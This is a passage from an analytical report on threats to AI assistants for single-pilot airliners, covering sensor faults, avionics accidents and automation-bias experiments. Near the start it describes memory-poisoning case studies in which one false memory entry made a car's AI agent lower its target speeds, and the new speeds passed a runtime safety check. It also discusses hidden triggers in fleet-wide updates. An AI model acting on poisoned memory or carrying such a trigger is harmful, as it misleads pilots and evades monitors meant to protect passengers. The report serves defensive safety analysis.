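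In the first case study, which used the language model Llama 3.1, a false entry in the first agent's memory stated that the car should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal problems. Across eight situations, some of them urgent, the target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. In the second case study, the false information came from roadside equipment and included a lower speed limit for maintenance work. One target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h, and another, in a residential area, from 45 to 9 km/h. The safety check accepted the new speeds in both studies because they were within its physical limits.

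A car should slow down when roadside equipment reports a lower limit, so the second study mainly shows the danger of accepting unauthenticated data. The first study is more worrying because one sentence in memory affected every later decision. However, it began with the false entry already in place, so it did not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to insert it. The studies covered few situations and a single model, so neither can show how often such attacks would succeed.

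An error could probably pass an aircraft's safety check in the same way. Suppose an assistant's memory contains a false note that the aircraft burns more fuel than its gauges show. The assistant might then recommend unnecessary diversions, each to a suitable airport along a safe route. A runtime monitor that checks only terrain, speed and fuel reserves would accept these. The slowdowns themselves are less applicable to aircraft. Unlike a car, which can crawl or stop, an aircraft has to keep flying, so a monitor should easily reject a dangerously low speed.

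Eslami and Yu also scored 15 threats by adding four ratings, each from 1 to 4:

severity = effect on safety + difficulty of detection + persistence + distortion of goals.

Memory poisoning scored 4 for a human-driven car whose AI had little independence, 12 for a human-driven car with highly independent AI, and 15 for a self-driving car with highly independent AI. The scores are the researchers' judgements, so a score of 15 does not mean the threat is nearly four times as serious as one scored 4. The scores still support the expectation that compromising an assistant becomes more dangerous as the assistant gains authority.

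Defences that work for office software may be too slow for machines. Hatami and colleagues cite a protective relay in a power grid that has to act every 4 milliseconds. One technique for spotting faked recordings needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, so it can help to verify an operator's command but cannot be part of the relay's control loop. Similarly, an aircraft assistant could spend 20 seconds checking a diversion during cruise, but not a command to avoid another aircraft.

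The survey also warns that an attacker could use fake evidence to persuade a human operator to approve an unsafe action. The pilot's approval is therefore a weaker safeguard if the assistant supplies all the evidence for the decision.

The aviation industry has only begun to address these problems. The Aerospace Industries Association reported that two standards bodies had started a joint subgroup on the cybersecurity of AI, and said the subject needed more attention. Conventional aircraft security is further along. In a July 2026 audit, GAO found that the FAA's certification processes matched the key security practices GAO had identified. This finding is encouraging for the networks and update systems around an assistant, but it does not show whether a learned model is secure.

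### One update for the whole fleet

A flawed or malicious update can affect every aircraft that installs it, wherever it flies, whereas false radio signals affect only aircraft within range of the transmitter. All the updated aircraft may also make the same mistake in the same circumstances. Eslami and Yu describe this risk for cars, where one malicious update or poisoned dataset could affect an entire fleet.

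Airlines can limit the damage by installing an update on a few aircraft first, but this mostly reveals common faults. Suppose that an update causes an error on one flight in 10,000. If ten aircraft each make four flights a day for two weeks, the airline gets 560 trial flights, and the chance of seeing the error at least once is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁶⁰ ≈ 5%.

If the airline then installs the update on 500 aircraft flying at the same rate, it can expect an error about every five days. A hidden trigger might cause no errors until the attacker used it, perhaps on many flights at once.

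Waiting too long to update is also risky, and AI has increased that risk. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. A model that helps attackers exploit flaws is a particular concern for aircraft because if operators are slow to fix a known flaw, attackers may not need to discover a new one.

Installing a software fix takes longer on an aircraft than it might in an office. The consultants' study for EASA explains that changes to aircraft software must preserve the aircraft's certification and that operators must coordinate security checks with the manufacturer. These steps reduce the chance that a hurried fix will introduce a new fault, but they give attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

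Switching off the assistant would be the quickest response to a suspected flaw. An airline that flies with two pilots at the controls could probably continue without it, but an airline whose approval for single-pilot flights depended on the assistant would have to find a second pilot for each flight or cancel the flight.

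## Physical faults and physical interference

Three events on airliners show that aircraft automation can also act on false data when nobody has attacked it. None of the aircraft carried an AI assistant, and their software followed fixed rules. The events are still the best available guide to what an assistant with authority over the controls might do with a broken sensor or a damaged computer.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

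The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The 737 MAX handled differently from earlier 737s at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

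On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the right one showed about 15. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, but the US NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

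MCAS accepted both false readings because it had no second value to compare them with. When the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again. Small shortfalls could therefore add up. If a pilot took out only 2 degrees each time, then after five rounds the stabiliser would be

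5 × (2.5 − 2) = 2.5 degrees

too far nose-down.

The crews had other problems at the same time. The aircraft's computers also used the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude and to warn of a stall, so the false reading made the captain's control column shake to signal a stall that was not happening and made the two pilots' instruments disagree. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals that Lion Air's pilots used. The NTSB later found that when Boeing tested how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, it had simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the other warnings that a failed sensor would cause.

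The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim that moved the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. On Flight 610, the captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up. After he handed over control, the first officer made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric trim, but they were flying too fast to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. When they restored the electric trim, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died.

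Boeing's revised MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree. The original flaw lay in how the sensor, the software and the pilots interacted, and engineers can miss such a flaw if they analyse each part separately. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that experts from regulators and NASA tried STPA, a method designed to examine such interactions. Most of them believed it would catch the MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, though they already knew how the accidents had happened.

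### A gap in the filter on Qantas Flight 72

Comparing several sensors is safer than trusting one, but the comparison can be flawed. Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, had three units that measured the angle of attack, airspeed and many other values. On 7 October 2008, as the aircraft cruised at 37,000 feet off Western Australia, one unit began to send brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) concluded in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the unit had probably put one measurement's label on another's value, so that an altitude could arrive labelled as an angle.

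The flight-control computers normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the middle one of the three values, the computers held the last good result for 1.2 seconds. They then used the next sample without checking it against the other units or smoothing it. A single short spike would have ended by then. On this flight, a second spike was present at exactly that moment, and the computers accepted it. The spikes reached 50.6 degrees. If the true angle was about 2 degrees, the average would have been

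(50.6 + 2) ÷ 2 ≈ 26 degrees.

The result was 26 degrees, which was within the range the computers accepted. Above 30 degrees, they would have switched off their stall protection. Two protective functions could then lower the nose, one with up to 4 degrees of elevator movement and the other with up to 6, and the computers added these commands together. A limit on sudden changes, which normally kept bad data out, slowed the return to the correct value.

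About two minutes before the nose dropped, the autopilot had disconnected and the crew had begun receiving a stream of messages, along with brief alarms that the aircraft was close to stalling and that it was flying too fast. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display, which were steady. According to the ATSB, no message suggested a problem with the flight controls. When the nose dropped, the captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before returning to its cruising altitude. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, it pitched down again, less severely. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

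The size of the crew mattered afterwards. The first officer was on a rest break, and a second officer had taken the right-hand seat. The captain asked for the first officer just before the first pitch-down, but the first officer reached the flight deck about five minutes after it began. From then on, the captain flew by hand while the other two pilots handled the radio, the cabin crew, the fault messages and the cabin pressure. In eMCO, a pilot might have had to manage those first five minutes alone.

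The crew called the airline's maintenance centre by satellite phone, and about 14 minutes later its staff told them that one unit seemed to be common to the fault messages. An assistant with a record of which messages depended on which unit might have made this diagnosis in seconds, provided that the assistant did not depend on the same unit.

Airbus later redesigned the filter. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* explains that the new version has no 1.2-second hold and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle readings oscillate.

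### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air pitched down without a command from the crew. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the preliminary account on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the NTSB's records. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the flight path after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa. JetBlue's defect report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, lists a message about a pitch fault in one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll.

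Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. It had found the weakness in ELACs running software version L104. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, because a worse malfunction could overstress the aircraft's structure. The order affected about 6,000 aircraft worldwide, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 aircraft in the United States might need work. On newer aircraft, the fix essentially undid a recent software update and took a few hours at most.

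The faulty input is less certain here than in the other two events. The preliminary account doesn't identify which value was wrong or why the software acted on it. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the original order in July, calls the computer's malfunction a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that lawyers for three passengers point instead to a switch from one ELAC to another. A notice from France's accident investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, describes a switchover as likely, but only relays early information from the US authorities. Both explanations could be right, since corrupted data in one computer might cause another to take over.

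The recall also shows how one update can put a whole fleet at risk. The directives cite a single pitch-down, so a trial of the update on a few aircraft would almost certainly have missed the weakness.

### Radiation, power and heat

High-energy particles from space collide with the atmosphere and produce other particles, including neutrons. If one of these hits a computer chip, it can flip a stored bit. EASA's *SIB No.: 2012-10R1*, a safety bulletin, calls such faults single event effects. According to Hands (2017), neutrons are most numerous at about 60,000 feet and 100 to 1,000 times less numerous at sea level, and solar storms can greatly increase the radiation. Airliners fly below that peak but are still exposed to far more neutrons than a laboratory on the ground, so an assistant could pass its ground tests and still have faults in cruise.

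Large learned models need a lot of memory, which gives particles more bits to hit:

expected flips = flips per bit per hour × number of bits × hours.

Suppose, for illustration, that memory errors flip one bit per trillion every hour. A model with a billion 16-bit weights would have a flip about every 60 hours, and a control program of 16 million bits would have one about every seven years. Memory with error correction repairs most single flips, and many others do little harm. In one common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than 0.001, but flipping the first bit of its exponent changes it to 32,768. The wrong value stays in memory until someone reloads the model.

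The ATSB (2011) found that there were no specific certification requirements for these effects. EASA and the FAA have since published guidance, which is listed in an article from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). The article suggests that bit flips may happen quite often at cruising altitude, but it gives no figures.

Overheating and power loss can also disrupt an assistant. A processor that overheats usually slows down, so the assistant's advice could arrive too late. After a serious electrical failure, airliners cut power to less essential equipment, which might include the assistant, just when the pilot is busiest. A restart could also erase anything held only in temporary memory, such as a record that the aircraft had flown through GNSS spoofing.

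Cold can also cause errors. *Faults in digital avionics systems threaten flight safety* (2025), by the security company Kaspersky's research arm ICS CERT, cites a case in which pilots entered correct data into a very cold laptop and got wrong take-off figures. They did not notice the error until the aircraft began to lift off unexpectedly, and they had to abandon the take-off at high speed.

### Shared sensors and unfamiliar conditions

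The faulty Qantas unit supplied about 90 measurements. An assistant would have to count them as a single source, as it would with positions that all depend on GNSS.

Rare faults are a particular problem for learned software because its training data may contain no examples of them. The Qantas fault occurred three times in 128 million hours of unit operation. With three units per aircraft, records of a million flight hours would contain on average

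3 × 1,000,000 × 3 ÷ 128,000,000 ≈ 0.07

examples. There is about a 93% chance that a model trained on those records would never have seen the fault.

The model might not flag a fault that it was not trained to recognize. Suppose engineers train it to sort fault messages into 20 known causes. Such models typically give each cause a score and scale the scores to add up to 100%. If the true cause is not among the 20, the scores still add up to 100%, and a wrong cause may get 95%. Designers can add a test of how closely the input resembles the training data. But emergencies are unusual, so a strict test might stop the assistant from answering when the pilot most needs help.

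Engineers can add simulated faults to the training data, but only those they have thought of. On the A330, peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment all missed the gap in the filter. Airbus could read the rule that had failed and rewrite it, but this may be impossible with a learned model.

### Deliberate physical interference

Someone with access to an aircraft or its parts on the ground could cause some of these faults on purpose. Such tampering might be hard to notice, since the Lion Air sensor got from a repair shop onto an airliner with a 21-degree error. Pilots inspect the outside of the aircraft before a flight and might see a damaged sensor or a dirty camera lens, but they cannot see a wrong calibration.

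Strong electromagnetic pulses can disrupt or damage electronics from a distance. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020) treats them as a cyber threat to military aircraft, but it also reproduces an industry definition of IUEI that excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. An assessment limited to IUEI could therefore overlook these pulses. Manufacturers already protect critical systems against lightning and powerful radio transmitters, which should help against a deliberate pulse. The field also weakens roughly in proportion to distance, so at 1 km it is about a hundredth as strong as at 10 metres. An assistant on a portable tablet would have less protection, because portable devices are not part of the aircraft's approved design.

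Lasers are a more familiar problem, and US pilots report thousands of incidents a year. A beam that dazzles the pilot on approach could also blind the camera that an assistant uses to find the runway. This would remove both visual checks on false radio guidance at once. The assistant should at least be able to recognise a washed-out image, stop using the camera and tell the pilot why.

### Telling a fault from an attack

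A false angle of attack looks the same on a display whether a bird, a particle or an attacker caused it. Investigators may not find the cause even when they have the aircraft, its recorders and the faulty unit, as the ATSB did in the Qantas case. The ATSB considered software errors, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval communication station near Learmonth, and found each unlikely. ATSB's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) susceptibility to single event effects* states that this model of unit was known to be susceptible to particle strikes, but the ATSB could not establish whether one had occurred. The faulty unit had failed in a similar way in 2006, passed its tests and gone back into service.

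A fault can also cause failures on many aircraft at once, so such failures don't prove an attack. In April 2015, pilots' tablets failed at several US airports, delaying 74 American Airlines flights. Kaspersky ICS CERT explains that the tablets failed because two versions of one airport chart had the same index number.

In the first few seconds, the pilot usually does not need to know whether the cause is a fault or an attack. The safest response to either is to fly with the instruments that still agree and stop using the doubtful one. The cause matters more for later decisions.

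| Decision | If the cause is a fault | If the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the equipment | This may clear the problem, as it did for the Qantas unit | Altered software may load again, and evidence may disappear |
| Switch to a backup | This works if the backup does not share the fault | The attacker may have reached the backup too |
| Warn others | A report after landing may be enough | Other aircraft may need a warning at once |

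A lone pilot who mistakes a fault for an attack might switch off useful equipment. After the opposite mistake, the pilot might keep restarting a system that an attacker still controls. An assistant should therefore show what it has detected, such as one airspeed reading that disagrees with two others, before it suggests a cause.

Attackers can also learn from faults. Safety engineers rely on the low probability that independent parts will fail together. If each of two sensors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both will fail is

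0.00001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Airbus knew that two matching false angles would make the A330's computers reject the one correct angle, but judged such a double failure extremely improbable. That calculation does not apply to an attacker who can alter both values.

The gap in the A330's filter affected the flight path once in more than 28 million flight hours, which the ATSB found acceptable under the certification rules for an effect of that severity. Someone who knew about the gap and could insert data might also have timed the data to trigger it at will. Getting access would have been the hardest part, and as of July 2025 Kaspersky ICS CERT knew of no publicly confirmed cyberattack on avionics. But if an attacker can reach a system, a flaw that random faults would almost never trigger may need fixing as urgently as a common one.

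## How a wrong assistant can mislead a pilot flying alone

False radio data, sensor faults and altered software can all cause an assistant to give wrong information with no sign that anything is wrong. Safety then depends on whether the pilot doubts the assistant in time. Simulator experiments suggest that airline pilots can reject false guidance when they can see for themselves that it is wrong. But in laboratory studies of automated aids, people often overlook problems that the aid doesn't report.

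### How a false reading becomes a decision

Suppose a pilot is alone at the controls of an airliner that took off with 40 tonnes of fuel. According to the flow meters, the engines have burned 18 tonnes, so the tanks should still hold 22. A false signal from the tank sensors puts the figure at 19. The missing fuel is

40 − 18 − 19 = 3 tonnes,

which could mean a leak or a bad reading. The assistant assumes a leak. From this false premise, it correctly calculates a shorter range, removes the distant airports from the map and ranks the others. The display looks convincing because all its pages agree, but they agree only because they use the same wrong figure. The assistant also offers a plausible explanation, a leak near the left engine, and recommends shutting that engine down. A real leak would get worse every minute, so the pilot feels pressed to act.

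A colleague might ask whether the gap is growing. If it is still 3 tonnes ten minutes later, a bad reading is more likely than a leak. A lone pilot might not think to ask, with nobody else in the cockpit to suggest it, and could shut down an engine needlessly while far from land.

A person makes a commission error by following a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, the person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not report it, as might happen if false tank readings concealed a leak. Both are signs of automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. A pilot can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true warning because earlier ones were false. An attacker could try to cause any of these errors. Training that makes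 pilots doubt wrong advice could also make them doubt true warnings.

### False warnings that pilots obeyed, then switched off

Some of the best evidence about airline pilots comes from *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020). Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulator during simulated attacks on three existing warning and guidance systems, none of them an AI assistant. Each pilot made every decision alone. The experimenter pressed some buttons on the pilot's orders and relayed air traffic control information, but gave no advice.

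In one test, TCAS repeatedly warned about aircraft that did not exist. All but one of the pilots followed its commands to climb or descend, as the rules require, for as long as they left the commands switched on. On average, they received four or five commands before switching to traffic alerts only. By the end of the flight, 26 of the 30 pilots had turned off the commands, and 11 of those had turned off the whole system. Two pilots turned back to the departure airport. Three others thought the warnings were false but kept obeying them because they considered it riskier to fly without the system.

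A false terrain alarm produced a similar pattern. It sounded about 500 feet above the ground on the approach to Birmingham, and 20 of the 30 pilots abandoned the landing. Many described this as an automatic response. When the alarm sounded again on the next approach, 11 of the 20 switched the system off, eight landed anyway and one went around again. In total, 12 pilots switched the system off, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight.

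These reactions were mostly sensible. The pilots obeyed an urgent warning when they had no time to investigate, and stopped obeying it after it had repeatedly proved false. But an attacker could exploit both responses by sending a few false commands, which might disturb the flight and then lead the pilot to turn off a protection that the aircraft needs later in the flight. The pilots who silenced the terrain alarm were mostly sure of their position over fairly flat ground. The same decision would be much more dangerous in mountains or cloud.

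The pilots dealt better with false landing guidance, which would have led them to touch down about 2 km too far along the runway. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that 26 of the 30 pilots abandoned the first approach, on average at 930 feet, with just over a minute left before touchdown. The other four landed because they had a good view of the runway. Lights beside the runway, which the attack did not affect, also showed whether the aircraft was too high.

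The 26 pilots who recognised that the guidance was wrong could not tell from that alone which alternative was safe. They chose five different ways to make the next approach. Nine used a satellite-based approach, which would have been a poor choice if the attacker was also spoofing GNSS.

The pilots all knew the experiment concerned cyberattacks, but not when the attacks would occur or which systems they would affect. The flights lasted about half an hour, so the pilots had little time to become bored or tired. Pilots said that poor visibility would have made the attacks harder to handle. They also named the lack of a second crew member as one of the simulation's main limits, though it makes the results more relevant to a pilot flying alone. The researchers did not repeat the flights with full crews, so the experiment did not measure how much a colleague would have helped.

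An assistant might also be harder to disbelieve than the systems in these tests. A pilot who hears a false "pull up" over a flat field can see that it is wrong. An assistant can give reasons for what it says, and a pilot in cruise usually can't check them by looking out of the window.

### Noticing a problem without understanding it

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when no alarm sounds. Thirty student pilots each flew a simulated Cessna 172 alone in three situations with false navigation or speed data, with no assistant or controller to talk to. Their experience ranged from a few hours of flying to a commercial licence or instructor rating.

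In one situation, false guidance could lead the student to the wrong airport in Fort Myers, Florida. The researchers could not falsify the simulator's moving map, which still showed the true position, so a student could discover the error by comparing the map with the main display. Students spent about 71% of the measured viewing time on the main flight display and related figures. In the two situations where the speed was false, they hardly looked at the map.

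Students took 47 seconds to respond on average, with the most experienced group taking 42 seconds and the beginners 52. Experience was also associated with better outcomes, but a faster response did not necessarily mean a correct diagnosis. Students at every level seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The researchers thought they also tended to look for evidence that supported their first idea, but this observation is tentative because a single analyst judged the behaviour and the team had not validated the method.

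The students' diagnosis was understandable, because two of the three situations falsified the indicated airspeed, which aircraft normally measure from air pressure, not GPS. Real spoofing would be more likely to falsify the ground speed, so these two situations resembled a failed airspeed instrument at least as much as a spoofing attack. They are still useful for studying how pilots react to a false premise. For example, the researchers counted it as dangerous if a student dived steeply to regain speed that the aircraft had never lost.

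An assistant could help at this point by listing several possible explanations and giving the pilot a quick way to tell them apart. If it confidently named the wrong one, it would give the pilot another reason to stop looking for the right one.

### When the aid itself is wrong

To learn how people respond to a machine's advice, researchers have to let some of it be wrong. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA in the 1990s, Skitka describes one such experiment. Eighty students, each working alone, performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

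The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six, or about 41%, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six false instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at catching its errors. This trade-off may be worthwhile when errors are rare and random, but less so when an attacker chooses them.

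Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Professional pilots have more training and far more to lose than the students, so the percentages should not be applied to them directly. The aid was also much simpler than a modern assistant, which can explain its advice and answer questions. Explanations might help a pilot find a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive, and this experiment can't show which.

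The JARVIS trial of AIR-DA used an actual AI assistant. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the team recorded where the pilots looked and which strategic decisions they made, and studied the effects on workload and situational awareness. It also wanted to know how much pilots need to be told about the AI before they trust it. The team was still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the trial. The published accounts mention no false data, so good results might show only that pilots work well with an assistant that is right.

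| Experiment | Participants | Working alone? | AI assistant? | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 30 airline pilots | Yes | No | Traffic and terrain warnings, landing guidance |
| Durieux and colleagues | 30 student pilots | Yes | No | Course, distance and speed |
| Skitka | 80 students | Yes | No, but half had a simple automated aid | Missing announcements and wrong instructions |
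| JARVIS trial | 21 commercial pilots | Not stated | Yes | None reported |

None of these experiments tested a professional pilot flying alone with an AI assistant that gave wrong advice. The concern is based on separate findings about pilots, false data and automated aids.

### Would a second pilot catch the error?

Airlines train crews to question each other. Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain that crew resource management, the aviation industry's teamwork training, grew out of accidents that investigators blamed on the crew. The training encourages pilots to ask for their colleagues' opinions and use their particular skills.

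How much a second pilot helps against a misleading assistant depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things:

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

Suppose each pilot misses 40% of false cues, close to the share of unannounced events that Skitka's students missed. If the pilots' errors are independent, the crew misses

0.40 × 0.40 = 16%.

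But if the second pilot catches only a tenth of what the first misses, the crew misses

0.40 × 0.90 = 36%.

A lone pilot would miss 40% of the assistant's errors. Removing the second pilot would multiply the number of missed errors by two and a half if the two pilots miss errors independently, but would increase it by only about a ninth if they mostly miss the same ones. Two pilots who read the same screen and accept the same explanation are probably closer to the second case. They would be closer to the first if one of them checked the assistant's claim against another instrument or called the controller.

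Skitka tested whether having a partner helps by comparing 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one member did the flying task. The other helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. Across all groups, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

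A finding of no significant difference does not rule out a small benefit, but it is harder to reconcile with the hopeful calculation. If the partners' omission errors had been independent, an overall average of 1.85 would imply about 2.6 errors for a lone student and 1.1 for a pair. With groups of this size, that gap is about four times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so the experiment should have detected it. If the partner caught only a tenth of what the other student missed, the gap would be about 0.2 errors, which the experiment would probably not have detected.

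This may be partly because people often make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an earlier study in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Skitka worked closely with Kathleen Mosier of NASA, and a parallel experiment at NASA's Ames centre found automation bias in professional pilots too. All of those pilots flew in pairs, so only the student experiment compared one person with two. Airline crews may do considerably better than the student pairs, because they practise cross-checking for years, follow set procedures for it, and don't usually do arithmetic exercises during a flight. The two experiments undermine the assumption that a second person will reliably catch a machine's mistake, but they don't show that a lone pilot is as safe as a pair.

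The diversion error in the European simulator research suggests that a colleague can help, since it went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back. Someone who has been away from the cockpit may look at the situation afresh. However, Rutten and colleagues explain that the returning pilot first needs a briefing, and that an incorrect briefing could mislead that pilot too. In the fuel example, a colleague who hears "we have a leak on the left side" starts from the same false premise.

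The returning pilot would judge the problem more independently if they checked the fuel figures and flight log before hearing the diagnosis. This would need only a small change of emphasis, because the researchers expected the resting pilot to review the aircraft's status, weather and logs while waking up, before the briefing. In an emergency, there may be no time for this review. Crews in the simulator found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

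With only one pilot on board, no colleague will return to the cockpit. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) concludes that the pilot would have to check their own work. Self-checking can work for some tasks, but the misunderstanding that caused the error may also affect the check. A pilot who believes there is a leak may check that the nearest airport is within range, its runway is long enough and the shutdown checklist is complete, but never recheck the tank reading.

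### Boredom and sudden workload

A misled pilot may also have had little to do for hours. In the European experiments, pilots flying alone reported boredom throughout and rated their workload as comfortable or lower. This is unsurprising in cruise, but long quiet periods make it harder to stay alert. According to the single-pilot report by Rutten and colleagues, there is little research on how boredom affects performance, and the studies they found relied on people's own ratings.

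The greater difficulty may come when the quiet period ends and the pilot, who has been watching, has to understand a problem, decide what to do and talk to the controller. According to the same report, the timing and type of such decisions are unpredictable, and researchers don't yet fully understand how a sudden rise in workload affects such decisions. Smith and colleagues mention studies in which pilots struggled with stall recovery, a familiar procedure, when the stall was unexpected.

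Lone pilots do not always perform worse. In one European experiment, crews handled an engine fire as well during an eMCO segment as at other times. That fire was easier to handle than a misleading assistant would be, because the warning was true and the crew had a checklist for it.

The European researchers also found that when a passenger fell ill, pilots who expected more work and ended their colleague's rest early had a lower workload than those who waited. But the researchers could not give detailed criteria for when a lone pilot should do this, since it depends on the flight and the pilot's condition. A wrong assistant could make the decision harder. If it presents the leak as understood and the diversion as ready, the pilot may see no reason to wake anybody.

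### Remedies that act on the pilot

The simplest remedy is to keep showing the pilot the raw data. In the fuel example, the assistant could show the fuel at take-off, the fuel burned and the tank reading next to its diagnosis, so that the pilot can see that the diagnosis depends on one number. The evidence is mixed. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen and still followed most of the false instructions. The airline pilots who rejected false landing guidance had the runway and its lights in front of them, where they were going to look anyway. Raw data are probably most useful when they are few and appear where the pilot already looks.

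Pilot unions want assistants to state how confident they are, and one prototype, IPAS, already does so. Skitka's results suggest that knowing an aid is fallible may not be enough. The students in her study estimated that the aid's announcements and instructions were about 82% reliable, when both were actually 94% reliable, yet they still followed its wrong instructions. An attack can also inflate the stated confidence, for example by supplying several spoofed positions that match. A statement that names the weak point, such as "this diagnosis depends on the tank sensors", might be more useful.

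Skitka also compared three forms of training and added the word "verify" to the aid's instructions for half of the participants. The table shows how many of the six false instructions participants followed after each form of training.

| Training | False instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check them | 3.31 |
| Told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

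Only the training about the errors significantly reduced commission errors, by about a third. The word "verify" had no effect, perhaps because it appeared with every instruction, right or wrong. None of the measures reduced omission errors. It may be easier to teach people to question an instruction than to keep looking for something that no instruction mentions. The students began the task soon after the training, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit would last.

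In the study by Smith and colleagues, 28 of the 30 pilots said that simulator training for cyberattacks would be valuable. They gave this opinion to the person who ran the experiment, and the researchers did not test whether trained pilots performed better. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which pilots lost some of their ability to monitor the flight during an attack, and a warning helped. Durieux and colleagues also recommend training on GPS spoofing, because even their more experienced students did not recognise it.

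Some of the airline pilots gave a warning of their own, that such training might teach people to ignore or distrust their systems. The danger is easy to underestimate because true warnings are so much more common than attacks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an airline's pilots receive 10,000 true warnings and 10 false ones in a year. Training reduces the share of false warnings they follow from 40% to 20%, but increases the share of true warnings they dismiss from 1% to 2%. It prevents

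10 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 2

deceptions, at the cost of

10,000 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 100

more dismissed true warnings. Training in specific checks, such as comparing a GPS position with a ground beacon, should carry less of this risk than a general message to be suspicious.

Deliberate disagreement is meant to replace the colleague who would ask awkward questions. The assistant could present the best argument against its own recommendation, or ask the pilot for a diagnosis before showing its own. Asking the pilot first protects independent judgement but takes too long for an urgent warning. None of these experiments tested either method, but both are worth trying because the students seemed to look for support for their first idea. An assistant working from false data may still miss the real flaw, so its counter-argument should start with the possibility that a reading is wrong. For the fuel leak,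 it could say that the tank sensors may be faulty and suggest checking in ten minutes whether the gap has grown.

A lone pilot can also ask someone outside the cockpit, such as a controller or maintenance engineer, who has not been looking at the assistant's display. The more experienced students were more likely to try the radio when unsure, which may be one of the better habits to teach. In the fuel example, though, an engineer who sees only the data sent from the aircraft would get the same false tank reading. The pilot would do better to describe the raw figures and ask what could explain them than to report a leak and ask where to land.

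## Ground control and automatic takeover when the pilot cannot act

Better evidence can change a misled pilot's mind, but it is no use if the pilot is unconscious or wants to crash. If that pilot is the only one on board, a computer or someone on the ground has to fly the aircraft. Either would need the power to override the cockpit controls, and an attacker who gained that power could control the aircraft without deceiving the pilot.

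### How often pilots collapse

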